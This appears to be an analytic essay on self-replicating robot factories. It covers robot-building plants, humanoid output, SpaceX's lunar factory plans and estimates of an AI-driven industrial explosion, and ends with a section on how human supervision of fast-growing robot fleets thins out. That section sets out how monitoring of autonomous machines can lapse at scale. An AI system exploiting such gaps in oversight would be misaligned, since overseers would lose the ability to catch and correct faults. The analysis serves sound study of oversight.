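In Munich, the German company Agile Robots builds robot arms and a humanoid called Agile ONE. *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots* (Koetsier, 2026) describes production lines where robots assemble other robots and people do the hardest parts, such as the hands and final assembly. Of the three plants, this is the clearest case of robots assembling robots. It also relies on outside suppliers, and Koetsier attributes part of the company's progress to the speed of its Chinese supply chain.

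### FANUC and Tesla

These plants are less advanced than some older ones at running without workers. A *lights-out factory* runs for long periods with no workers on the floor. FANUC, the Japanese company that in 1980 announced a plant where robots would make robots, has run lights-out production near Mount Fuji since the early 2000s. According to the company, its robots could build about 50 robots in 24 hours and run for as long as 30 days without supervision.

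FANUC's industrial arms are easier to build than humanoid robots. An arm has about six joints and a rigid metal body, and its design changes slowly, so engineers can prepare tools and fixtures for each step. A humanoid has dozens of joints, a lot of wiring and often a soft covering, and its maker may redesign it every year.

Tesla found out how much this matters when it tried to automate most of the assembly of its Model 3 car. It had planned to make 5,000 a week by the end of 2017 and missed the target by a wide margin. One robot was supposed to place fibreglass mats on battery packs but could not pick up the fluffy material reliably. Engineers later found that the cars did not need the mats. Tesla removed a complicated network of conveyor belts and gave some of the work back to people. Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote in April 2018 that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake"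 and that "humans are underrated". The company reached 5,000 cars a week at the end of June, with the help of an extra assembly line in a tent.

Robot software is much better since then, and UBTECH uses movable equipment that can switch between models instead of a fixed line. Soft, small and awkward parts are still a problem. People fit the hands in Munich, XPENG's chief executive describes IRON's hands as unfinished, and MERICS lists dexterity among UBTECH's unsolved problems. A robot with hands cannot make a complete copy of itself unless it can assemble them.

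### How many robots the world makes

Denain and Rivière estimated world output in 2025 for five types of robot and the doubling time of annual output from 2022 to 2025.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
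| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

Robotic arms do most of the industrial work, and their production is growing slowly. Production of humanoid robots is growing fast, but from a very small base. Denain and Rivière called the humanoid trend "probably anomalous" because most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing, and few of the robots could do much useful work.

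The trend has continued. TechNode (2026) reported that about 19,100 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, up from roughly 5,100 a year earlier, a doubling time of a little over six months. Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. Industrial and commercial uses accounted for more than 70% of shipments, up from about 50% a year earlier, so demand may be shifting towards practical work, although commercial uses can include greeting visitors in a showroom.

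Counts vary with the definition of a humanoid. AGIBOT (2026), the largest manufacturer, cites Counterpoint Research's count of more than 22,000 for the same six months. Neither total could include all 16,123 humanoids that UBTECH sold, because AGIBOT and its rival Unitree together shipped about 14,300. Figures for industrial robots are also hard to reconcile. China's statistics bureau counted 635,056 in the first seven months of 2026, more than Denain and Rivière's estimate of robotic arms worldwide in all of 2025.

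Humanoid factories also need a supply of parts. Denain and Rivière compared the world's supply of each part with the number one robot requires. Cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring are plentiful. The tightest constraint is the precision reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint that lowers the motor's speed and increases its turning force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers.

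The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 fairly basic humanoids at six each. It also makes about 2 million cycloidal reducers, enough for the same number of humanoids at four each. The 12 million strain wave reducers, which suit tight spaces such as wrists, would be enough for a million. The actual limits are lower because some reducers go into other products.

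Half a million is about 30 times the output of 2025, so reducers do not yet limit humanoid production. Better hands would bring that limit closer because they need more reducers. IRON's two hands have 42 of its 76 degrees of freedom, or independent directions of movement. Denain and Rivière's basic robot lacks such hands, and they estimate that very dexterous ones could triple the number of reducers per robot or more. However, reducers are much easier to make than chips. Their tolerances are in micrometres instead of nanometres, and a reducer factory needs no clean room.

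To supply itself, a humanoid robot factory would therefore have to make precise gears as well as assemble robots. None of the three plants is known to do both on the same site, and the published accounts of "robots building robots" are mainly about final assembly, the last of many production stages.

### What SpaceX has announced

Musk also runs SpaceX, and for years he treated the Moon as a distraction from Mars. On 8 February 2026 he announced that SpaceX had shifted its focus to building a "self-growing city" on the Moon, which it could achieve in less than ten years. *Musk Embraces the Moon* (2026) quotes his reasoning that ships can leave for the Moon every 10 days and arrive in two days, while the planets line up for a trip to Mars only once every 26 months. Engineers could therefore replace failed equipment with a better version much sooner on the Moon, which would help anyone building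 a self-expanding factory because the first machines are likely to fail often.

Three days later Musk told staff at xAI, his AI company, which SpaceX had just acquired, that factories in the lunar city would build satellites carrying AI computers and a mass driver would send them into deep space. A mass driver is a long track on which electromagnets accelerate a payload, so it needs electricity but no rocket fuel. The Moon suits it because gravity is weak and there is no air to slow the payload. A satellite has to reach about 2.4 kilometres a second to escape the Moon. Accelerating at 100 times Earth's gravity, it would need a track about 3 kilometres long. A delicate satellite that could withstand only 10 times Earth's gravity would need about 30 kilometres.

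SpaceX repeated the plan in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the factories would use lunar raw materials and chips from Earth. *SpaceX Envisions Robots Building AI Satellite Factories on the Moon* (eWeek, 2026) lists aluminium, titanium and silicon as possible local materials and reports that other components would also come from Earth. The chips are vitamin parts, but they are also the reason for building the satellites, and SpaceX would use lunar materials mainly to hold, power and cool them.

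In August, on SpaceX's first earnings call as a public company, Musk added that robots would build the factories from equipment shipped to the surface. He conceded that the idea "sounds totally nuts". eWeek reports that SpaceX has disclosed no plan for deploying the robots, no investment figure and no timeline, and has not said whether it would use Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. The company's launch business lost $542 million in the same quarter (Kovac, 2026, *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*).

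Musk's intended scale far exceeds the output that the 1980 study projected for its early years. The Space Review's *Musk's Moon mania* quotes a memo in which Musk writes of launching 500 to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellites a year from the Moon. By comparison, American AI data centres used about 4 gigawatts in 2024. If each ton of satellite could support 100 kilowatts of computing, launching 500 terawatts a year would take 5 billion tons of satellites. In the 1980 study's fast case, a 100-ton seed produces only 3.7 billion tons a year after 36 calendar years.

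Some experts think the direction is sensible but doubt the dates. Jaret Matthews, a former SpaceX employee who runs the lunar rover company Astrolab, told *Fortune* that nobody planning industry on the Moon imagines human workers "wrenching on things there". Ryan Westerdahl, a former SpaceX engineer, said that Musk is usually off by a few years. *The Space Review* raises the possibility that satellite factories are decades away. Robert Zubrin, a long-standing advocate of settling Mars, however, calls the plan a huge mistake because he thinks the Moon lacks the resources for a self-sustaining city.

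Transport is also an obstacle. Starship, the rocket that would carry the equipment, had made 11 test flights by February 2026, all suborbital and with mixed results. It also has to refuel in space to carry heavy cargo to the Moon, and SpaceX had repeatedly delayed the first demonstration of that refueling.

Quartz distinguishes two things that people might mean by a factory on the Moon. One is a small shed where machines assemble imported parts, and the other is a whole industrial chain that mines, refines, manufactures, repairs and expands. SpaceX's description falls between them, because it includes local materials but names satellites as the product. A factory could make satellites for decades without ever making an excavator, a furnace or a robot. The phrase "self-growing city" implies that the machines would multiply too, but Musk does not explain how in his statements.

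### Bases, helium and oxygen

NASA's programme is more modest and is backed by contracts. On 7 November 2026 the agency selected eight companies, including SpaceX, Blue Origin and Lockheed Martin, to compete for up to $10 billion of work delivering equipment to the Moon over the next decade. It also awarded $1.3 billion to Blue Origin, Impulse Space and Arrow Science and Technology for separate tasks, such as moving cargo and surveying the surface with drones.

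NASA plans to build its Moon Base near the south pole in three phases. Robots first explore possible sites. NASA intends to add power, cargo transport and communications between 2029 and 2032, and to make the base habitable for astronauts after that. Osmonbekov describes other contracts for generating electricity and transmitting it wirelessly. A lunar factory would need all of this, but the base itself can run on machines from Earth. The base would give a future factory power, landing sites and possibly people nearby, which the 1980 designs did not assume.

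China also plans a base near the south pole, the International Lunar Research Station, with Russia as its main partner. The two countries aim to have a basic version by about 2035. Towards the end of this decade, China intends to send a lander, Chang'e-8, to test ways of using lunar soil, including as building material.

Some companies hope to sell lunar materials sooner. Interlune, a Seattle company, wants to extract helium-3, a rare form of helium that is used to cool quantum computers and might one day fuel fusion reactors. In 2025 it agreed to supply the US Department of Energy with three litres by 2029. SpaceX's S-1 mentions more than a million tons of "rare materials" for quantum computing and nuclear energy, which probably means helium-3.

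Three litres of helium-3 weigh about 0.4 grams. At 10 parts per billion, a fairly good concentration for lunar soil, a machine would have to process 40 tons of soil to collect that much, even if it recovered all the helium-3. A company that succeeded would gain experience in digging, moving and heating soil in bulk, which any self-expanding factory would need. It would learn little about making parts, because the product is a gas and the rest of the soil goes back on the ground.

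Oxygen extraction comes closer to manufacturing. Lunar oxygen is bound in minerals with silicon, iron and other metals, so a process that frees the oxygen can leave useful metal behind. In 2023 a NASA team used a laser to heat simulated lunar soil in a vacuum chamber and released oxygen as carbon monoxide. The vacuum brought the test closer to lunar conditions than the Mauna Kea tests, which took place in the open air.

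Blue Origin, the rocket company, has taken the chemistry furthest towards a usable product. It melts simulated lunar soil and passes an electric current through it, which separates iron, silicon and aluminium from the oxygen. In 2023 the company announced that it had purified the silicon and made solar cells from it, along with wire and protective glass. This is evidence for Metzger and colleagues' assumption that early lunar machines could make solar cells, and against Shubov's view that the work is too delicate for a lunar base. But Blue Origin did it in a laboratory on Earth, where skilled people could run and repair the equipment.

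Simulated lunar soil is crushed rock from Earth, mixed to resemble regolith. It cannot reproduce every property of real lunar soil, which researchers have only in small amounts. In 2024 a Chinese team reported that heating soil from the Chang'e-5 mission produced water, as hydrogen from the solar wind reacted with iron oxides in the grains. The results in this section are for gas, water, metal and a few components, and making a machine from lunar soil would require many more steps.

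### The four-phase ladder

We can compare all these cases using the 1980 team's four development phases. They run from phase A, in which a robot copies itself from finished parts, to phase D, in which it starts from soil.

| Case | Nearest phase | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| UBTECH, Liuzhou | A, in part | Its robots carry materials but need people and other machines to assemble a robot |
| XPENG | A, in part | The line assembles IRON, but IRON does not assemble anything there yet |
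| Agile Robots, Munich | A, in large part | People fit the hands and do final assembly |
| FANUC | A, nearly complete for assembly | Engineers still set up, supply and expand the plant |
| Blue Origin's solar cells | D, for a few components | A laboratory made them on Earth, with no machine that copies itself |
| SpaceX's lunar factory | None so far; the plan includes mining, as in D | SpaceX has only announced it |
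| NASA's and China's bases | None | Their plans do not depend on machines that make more machines |

No case completes phase A under the strict test, in which one robot builds a second and the second builds a third. The Liuzhou plant has the start of such a loop because it uses the Cruzr robots it makes. A finished robot could help build the next one, though it would be one helper among many. FANUC came closer two decades ago with simpler machines, but its arms make other arms only inside a factory that people designed for the task.

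Several projects have also skipped ahead to later stages. Blue Origin has worked on phase D without attempting phase A, and SpaceX proposes to make satellites from local materials before anyone has shown a robot that can copy itself. Developing the stages separately is reasonable, and Metzger and colleagues proposed something similar. But success at one stage, such as making a good solar cell, is weak evidence that another will work, such as having a robot assemble a hand.

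Taken as a single factory, Chinese industry already turns ore into robots, as phase D requires, but with people at every stage. Denain and Rivière point out that suppliers, robot makers and customers sit in the same manufacturing clusters, and mines and smelters supply them with metal. On Earth a robot maker can automate one stage at a time and buy everything else from nearby companies. A lunar factory would have no such suppliers, so its machines would have to refine metal, cast parts and make gears as well as assemble the finished product, or wait for parts from Earth.

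## How fast could industry grow if machines did all the work?

Industry grows slowly because workers, unlike machines, cannot be manufactured. Physical output in the United States takes decades to double. Robots that could do every job in a mine, a smelter, a power station and a factory would remove this limit. They would build and run factories that make more robots, which would then do the same. Researchers call the resulting growth an *industrial explosion*, and their estimates of its doubling time range from a few weeks to about two years.

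The shorter the doubling time, the less time people have to notice and correct a mistake. Suppose that every new robot has a bad motor design, and engineers need six months to trace the fault. If the number of robots doubles every year, the faulty ones will by then equal about 40% of the original fleet. If it doubles every six weeks, they will outnumber the original fleet 19 to 1. Fast growth also makes routine checks less effective. When a fleet doubles every year, at least half of the robots at each annual inspection will have been built since the last one.

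### Three stages

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar set out the argument in 2025. They expect three stages: AI-directed human labour, autonomous robot factories and nanotechnology. Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill call the last two "autonomous replicators" and "atomically precise manufacturing" in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a 2026 Forethought podcast.

AI-directed human labour needs no new robots. Software plans the work and coaches people as they do it, perhaps through an earpiece. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the best manual workers are two to six times as productive as average ones, and that AI could bring most people close to that level. After including better-run firms and office workers who take manual jobs once AI has replaced them, they estimate roughly ten times today's physical output. For example, a fourfold gain per worker, a 25% gain from better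 management and a doubled workforce would together multiply output by ten.

That looks high as an estimate of output. A welder who works four times as fast also needs four times as much steel, and advice doesn't increase the supply of steel. Some of the best workers may also be ahead because they have better equipment.

In the stage of autonomous robot factories, machines also do the physical work. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar used two rough methods to estimate how fast robots could multiply if they built one another with today's physical technology and plenty of AI labour. They concluded that a doubling would take something like a year, rather than a month or a decade.

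The doubling time would then shrink as manufacturers learned. Davidson and Hadshar assume that if robots become twice as easy to make, their number grows twice as fast. Across the economy, costs have halved about once every three doublings of production. Computer chip costs halved with every fifth of a doubling, and Davidson and Hadshar expect robot costs to halve every one to five doublings. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, assumes that costs fall by 20% with each doubling, so they also halve after about three.

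Starting from a doubling time of one year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months, and the three after that nine months. The number of robots would grow 512-fold in five and a quarter years. If the pattern never stopped, the number would become infinite after six years, which is impossible. Davidson listed this problem among the objections to explosive growth in an earlier report for Open Philanthropy. The learning therefore has to run out at some point, but past learning rates are not enough to predict when.

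Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate the final speed limit. Rats can double in number in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. Both have brains, so complicated bodies with control systems can evidently copy themselves that fast. Nanotechnology might match them because very small machines can build very small parts quickly. But industrial machines would have to make turbines, cement and chips as well as copies of themselves, so animal doubling times don't show how fast a whole industry could double.

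### What each industry buys from the others

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reached a similar figure of about one year from government statistics in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He sets out the full calculation in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

He uses input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. To these tables Binder adds how much equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out. For every product,

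output = inputs used up + wear replaced + growth rate × equipment needed

The maximum growth rate is the highest rate at which this balance holds for all 398 industries at once, with nothing left over for consumers. John von Neumann, who designed the self-copying constructor, also worked out how to calculate it.

An economy with only two industries shows how the method works. A metal works uses 50 tons of machines, robots included, to make 100 tons of metal a year. A machine shop uses 75 tons of machines to turn that metal into 100 tons of new machines. Ore and energy are free, and a tenth of all machines wear out each year. Of the 100 tons of new machines, 12.5 replace worn ones and 87.5 expand the two industries in proportion:

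growth rate = (100 − 12.5) / 125 = 0.70 a year

If new machines start work as soon as they are finished, this economy doubles in ln 2 / 0.70 = 0.99 years.

Fast growth requires the right mix of industries. With 100 tons of machines in the metal works and only 25 in the machine shop, the shop could make just 33 tons of machines a year. Most of the metal would pile up unused, and the growth rate would drop to 0.17.

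For the real American economy with free labour, Binder finds a growth rate of 0.61 a year, or a doubling time of 1.1 years. He then adds the cost of the robots and computers that replace workers. A robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four people, because it runs day and night. A server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and does the thinking for about 130. The table gives his growth rates as doubling times in months. Each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

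| Condition added | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night, with normal stoppages | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Buildings take 6 months and equipment 1 month to come into use | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

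Similar calculations for other rich countries give doubling times of roughly one to two years. In theoretical work, the economists Trammell and Korinek also find that automating production would greatly raise growth even if people still did all the research.

The calculation assumes that machines can do every job in the industries that matter, and that each industry keeps its 2017 production methods and uses its inputs in fixed proportions. It also assumes that the economy does not trade and, except in the last row, that it reinvests everything.

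A tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computers matters more than Binder's article suggests. In his own calculation, it lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18 for plants that run day and night. The robots of 2026 also fall well short of his assumptions. UBTECH's Walker S2 is at most half as efficient as a person, so even if it never stopped, it would replace at most two workers instead of four.

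The yearly doubling also assumes that the economy already has the right mix of industries. Machinery makes up about 1% of American output today and would have to make up 17%. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the change from today's mix. If people save half their income and new plants take six months to come into use, energy output takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 to double again. So even on these assumptions, people would see several years of fairly visible change before the fastest growth began.

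In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets industries switch to better known methods. Mines and factories without people need no offices, canteens or driver's cabs. Machines can be cheaper and wear out sooner, because in an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years does most of its work when it is a tiny part of all machinery. Some old methods also become attractive again. A 1947 steel mill employed many workers but needed less machinery per ton, which is worthwhile if robots are cheap. These changes cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. An engineer who commented on the post got about five weeks, mainly by shrinking everything in a machine shop to a fifth of its size.

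### Chips, gears and copper

Economists often object that one slow step can hold up all the others. Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that such weak links would restrain growth from AI. If machines do 19 of 20 tasks at almost no cost, output still depends on the twentieth. Binder replies that people freed from the other 19 tasks could move to that one, so production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This works for packing boxes but less well for a task such as tuning a chip-making machine, which most people could not learn in a few months.

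Chips are the most likely bottleneck. Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* doubted that chip production could double every year, because it is complex and new plants take a long time to build. Binder answered that chips account for a small share of all equipment, and that industry can make up for long lead times by building more capacity. But he had not studied the question in detail, and in Part 4 he accepts that robots, vehicles and chips might limit growth more than energy or metals.

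Input-output tables are not enough to determine how fast such an industry could grow. They group many kinds of machine into one product, so they would not show a shortage of a single irreplaceable machine.

The precision gears in robot joints look easier to scale up. Denain and Rivière expect current plans to raise output fourfold by 2030, and they consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible if demand surged. The larger increase would supply enough gears for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year, compared with a maximum of about half a million now.

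Metals would become harder to mine as industry used up the best ore. Copper is the main concern. Mines worked ore with about 2% copper in 1900 and about 0.5% today. If the economy grew tenfold, Binder estimates that the poorest ore in use would contain 0.15% and that each ton of copper would need 3.3 times as much mining equipment. Below about 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate grains, and extracting it takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times more energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring. For the same current, an aluminium cable needs a cross-section about 60% larger but weighs half as much. Binder finds that poorer metal ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year, because iron is plentiful and mining is a small part of the economy.

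His estimates go no further than a tenfold increase in the size of the economy, which yearly doubling would pass in under three and a half years. They are good evidence that metals would not prevent the first few doublings, but provide little evidence about the tenth doubling.

### Energy

Oil would run short early. Binder calculates that there is enough left to build roughly one more copy of the world's present buildings and machines. Coal would last much longer, but burning it at that scale would greatly damage the climate. In his model, an economy that used only solar power and four-hour batteries, at the costs expected for 2030, would double in 18 months, compared with 11 months for one that burns fossil fuels. The solar figure is probably too optimistic, because Binder agreed with a reader's objection that four hours of storage is too little for a reliable supply.

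The energy payback time gives a firm upper limit. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 a day needs ten days to repay its cost, and an economy that runs on such panels cannot grow by more than a tenth a day. In general,

maximum growth rate = 1 / payback time

Binder estimates a payback time of about 1.6 years for today's large solar plants, including everything their suppliers use. Growth is then at most 0.64 a year, so doubling takes at least 13 months. Lemoine (2025) concludes in *Energy and Growth* that only a manufactured source of energy, such as solar panels, can support growth in the long run. For that, the panels must either return enough energy for what goes into them or be made by robots that other robots have made.

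Part 4 also describes a much lighter solar system. Its panels last one year instead of 25, so they need far less protective material. Including storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system would generate as much energy as it took to make in about ten days. After adding the factories that make it and the time they take to build, Binder gets a minimum doubling time of 16 days. Nobody has built anything like it, and it relies on a type of solar cell that manufacturers do not yet produce on a large scale. The 16-day limit is based on energy supply alone, and the rest of industry might take far longer to double.

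### Waiting, testing and asking permission

A half-finished factory ties up steel and machines but makes nothing. If every new machine in the two-industry economy took six months to come into use, its doubling time would rise from 12 months to 16. The same delay has a proportionally larger effect when growth is faster. If the machines became ten times as productive, the economy would double in one month without the delay and in three and a half months with it.

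Denain and Rivière report that Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. A similar project outside China usually takes two years or more. Binder expects robot crews to match the fastest builders, and his fastest figures also leave out all the time that regulators and administrators take, including the wait for permits.

Binder expects regulation to slow the expansion but not stop it, because the profits would be huge and some country would always allow the robots, partly out of fear that a rival would gain power by moving first. *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a 2023 review of nine objections to the idea of explosive growth, reaches a less confident conclusion. It finds such growth plausible and most of the objections unlikely to be decisive, but lists the strength of regulation and physical bottlenecks among the uncertainties that rule out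 high confidence.

Machines also have to learn how to do physical work, and trials with real materials take time. Skilled trades depend on know-how that people find hard to put into words. Binder argues that an AI able to do all remote office work would already be good at picking up such knowledge, and that many copies could train at once and share what they learned. A thousand robots can practise a weld side by side, but adding robots does not shorten a test of whether a bearing lasts five years. Trials can also fail. According to Part 4, industry still makes titanium by an old, energy-hungry process because every attempt to replace it has failed.

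Lack of demand could also limit growth. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy a new car every other day. Another replied that factories can keep building for one another whether or not people want the products, and that an arms race has no natural limit. Binder's answer is that ordinary consumer demand could sustain growth in the early years. Giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is enough demand for three or four doublings. After that, growth would continue only if the machines' owners wanted it for its own sake or for power over others.

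These replies all assume that AI and robots have learned to do the work, which they cannot yet do. Vasco Grilo made this point when he reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder. Grilo thinks the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little information about how likely it is. Binder partly concedes this, writing that economists who predict slow growth may be right if full automation never happens.

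### How fast have real industries grown?

Some industries have doubled their output in less than a year when a war created sudden demand. Denain and Rivière compared yearly growth before and after such shocks. The last column gives the doubling time implied by the growth after each shock.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | none | 4.65-fold | 5 months |
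| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 6 months |
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
| American and European artillery shells, Ukraine war | none | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Small video-guided drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 30 months |

Davidson's list for Open Philanthropy includes the objection that no part of the economy has ever grown explosively. The wartime figures weaken that objection, but they are poor evidence that a whole economy could double that fast. Tank makers took over car factories, along with their machine tools, steel and workers. A single industry can grow quickly by drawing on others in this way. When the whole economy has to double, there are no other industries to draw on, so the slowest-growing essential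 industry limits how fast the economy can grow.

New industries also took time to start. Even with huge government spending, the American synthetic rubber industry took four years to grow from almost nothing. Denain and Rivière considered what would happen if demand for robots jumped at the end of 2027, with people still running the factories. They think making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible.

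### Slower on the Moon, then perhaps freer

Binder's figures do not apply to the Moon, because the American industries in his tables rely on air, water, oil and one another. A lunar industry would almost certainly grow more slowly at first, because it would start with only what rockets could land, while the first robot factories on Earth could buy what they lacked from an economy with about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment. NASA's growth table assumes one doubling every two calendar years. At that rate, a 100-ton seed would take 27 years to become a million tons of machinery, and landing 1,000 tons instead would save about seven years.

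Night on the Moon lasts two weeks. In Binder's model, adding four hours of battery storage to a solar-powered economy on Earth lengthens its doubling time from 12 months to 18. A lunar factory would need nearly 90 times as many hours of storage to run through the night on solar power. Alternatively, it could shut down at night and lose half its working time, use nuclear power, or be built on one of the few polar ridges that are sunlit for most of the year.

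Lunar dust damages seals and bearings because it is sharp, with no wind or water to smooth it. If dust raised wear in the two-industry economy from 10% to 40% a year, the doubling time would rise from 12 months to 21. Poor ore is another handicap. Average soil in the dark plains has about one-seventieth of the copper concentration at which extraction on Earth becomes extremely costly.

Once a lunar industry was well established, it would have more freedom to expand than industry on Earth. Solar panels on all of Earth's land would supply about 6,000 terawatts, some 330 times as much power as people use now. If power use doubled every year, it would reach that level in a little over eight years, but people would object much sooner because they need the land for farms, towns and forests. The Moon's surface is only about a quarter the size of Earth's land area, but nobody lives or grows food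 there. A lunar plant would also have no river to pollute and few rival claims to its site. If it could make its own chips, or kept receiving them from Earth, it could keep doubling beyond the size at which a plant on Earth would face lawsuits and protests. It would also have no neighbours to report smoke, noise or an unexpected new building.

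## Why does human oversight weaken as such a system grows?

When a factory doubles in size every year, so does the number of machines that people should check. To keep up, the owner would have to hire and train enough people to double the inspection staff each year, but one reason to build such a factory is to need fewer people. If the staff stays the same size, it sees a smaller share of the plant every year. Growth can also make it harder for supervisors to understand what they see, or to know whether their instruments are accurate.

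### How many robots one person can supervise

*Fan-out* is the number of robots one person can supervise at an acceptable standard. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working well enough after a person last attended to it. Interaction time is how long the person needs to understand the robot's situation and give it new instructions.

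fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The extra 1 is the robot that has the person's attention at that moment.

Suppose a plant has 992 robots. Each can work for 30 minutes without attention, and each check takes one minute. The fan-out is 30/1 + 1, or 31, so 32 supervisors can cover the plant, checking each robot every 31 minutes. The table shows what happens if the plant keeps doubling and the number of supervisors on duty stays at 32.

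| Doublings | Robots | Robots per supervisor | Time between checks | Supervisors needed to keep to 31 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 992 | 31 | 31 minutes | 32 |
| 1 | 1,984 | 62 | 62 minutes | 64 |
| 3 | 7,936 | 248 | 4 hours | 256 |
| 5 | 31,744 | 992 | 17 hours | 1,024 |
| 7 | 126,976 | 3,968 | 2.8 days | 4,096 |
| 10 | 1,015,808 | 31,744 | 22 days | 32,768 |

After ten doublings, each robot gets one minute of attention about every 22 days, even if all 32 posts are staffed day and night. Meeting the original standard would take 32,768 people on duty at once, or about 138,000 employees working 40-hour weeks.

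A robot that needed help every 30 minutes to keep working would stand idle for nearly all of those 22 days, and the plant would stop growing. A plant can outgrow its supervisors only if its robots keep working without them, so steady growth is a poor sign of good supervision. Olsen and Goodrich warn that measures of a robot's current progress can be very wrong, for example when a robot is quickly approaching its target but driving into a dead end. A factory robot could likewise work at full speed for 22 days from a faulty drawing.

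The formula also overstates how many robots one person can supervise if the interaction time includes only giving orders. A supervisor who switches to another robot first has to work out what it is doing and what has gone wrong. Olsen and Goodrich think this switching is probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. If switching added a minute to each check in the example, fan-out would fall from 31 to 16, and the original plant would need 62 supervisors. Switching is harder when the robots differ, and a self-expanding factory may keep adding new types.

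Someone also has to decide which robot to check next. Checking them in turn is simple, but the supervisor will probably miss brief problems, just as a guard who views security cameras in sequence will probably miss a quick break-in. Software that shows the guard the camera with the most movement could select one pointed at waving trees on a windy night. Similarly, software that looks for robots making no progress may keep sending the supervisor back to one with a broken wheel.

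Supervisors can find a common fault by checking only some of the robots. In the plant with a million robots, 32 people could still make about 46,000 checks a day, enough for one robot in 22. If 100 robots were making the wrong part, random checks would have a 99% chance of reaching at least one on the first day. With 10 such robots the chance would be 37%, and with only one it would be 4.5%. A fixed staff could therefore still find widespread faults in a very large plant, if a one-minute check is enough to recognise them.

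Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, also use the formula in reverse to calculate how much effort each interaction takes. An outsider could use it to test an owner's claims. For example, if one person supervises 1,000 robots with one-minute checks, each robot must go almost 17 hours between checks.

### Swarms, taxis and mines

One person can direct well over 100 robots, at least for a few hours. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes a trial that DARPA, the American military research agency, held at an army urban training site in November 2021. The swarm had up to 139 drones and 44 ground robots, plus as many as 100 simulated vehicles. It searched the site for markers that stood for hazards, people and useful information. The commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed a model of the site, and usually gave orders to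 groups. In an account by Oregon State University, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments, because nobody could drive so many vehicles individually.

The researchers estimated the commander's workload every five seconds, mainly from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. Only 3.2% of 12,181 estimates passed the threshold for overload. This result is a limited guide to factories because the two commanders had helped to develop the system, their shifts lasted between 1 and 3.5 hours, and other staff watched for safety hazards and changed batteries. The noise meter also failed at some point in every measured shift, and the researchers used a model to estimate visual workload because the headset left no room for an eye tracker. Workload is also weak evidence of whether a commander would notice one robot doing the wrong job.

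Driverless taxis have run for much longer with remote staff. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents are on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. The agents answer questions that a car sends when its software is uncertain, but they do not watch the cars continuously. The software decides whether to follow their advice. The fleet provides more than 400,000 rides a week, so the agents have, on average, at most 1 minute and 46 seconds for each ride.

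This ratio works only if the cars seldom need help. In *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey reports that Waymo and six other companies all refused to disclose how often their cars need it. The companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But federal investigators found that a Waymo car had asked a remote agent for help, relied on the agent's wrong information, and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended.

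Factory robots could also call a supervisor when they need help. If each robot in the million-robot plant called once every 100 days, the plant would generate about 10,000 calls a day, and each of the 32 supervisors would receive one every four and a half minutes. At a minute per call, that is a light load. A small staff could keep an enormous plant running this way, but they would learn only of the problems the robots detected.

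Mining companies supervise whole sites from a distance. Rio Tinto runs driverless trucks at iron mines in Western Australia from a control room in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. Crews at the mines still maintain the trucks, just as other staff changed the batteries in the swarm trial. These crews can notice things that the operators in Perth miss. An automated factory on the Moon would have no such crew.

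### Operators who rarely operate

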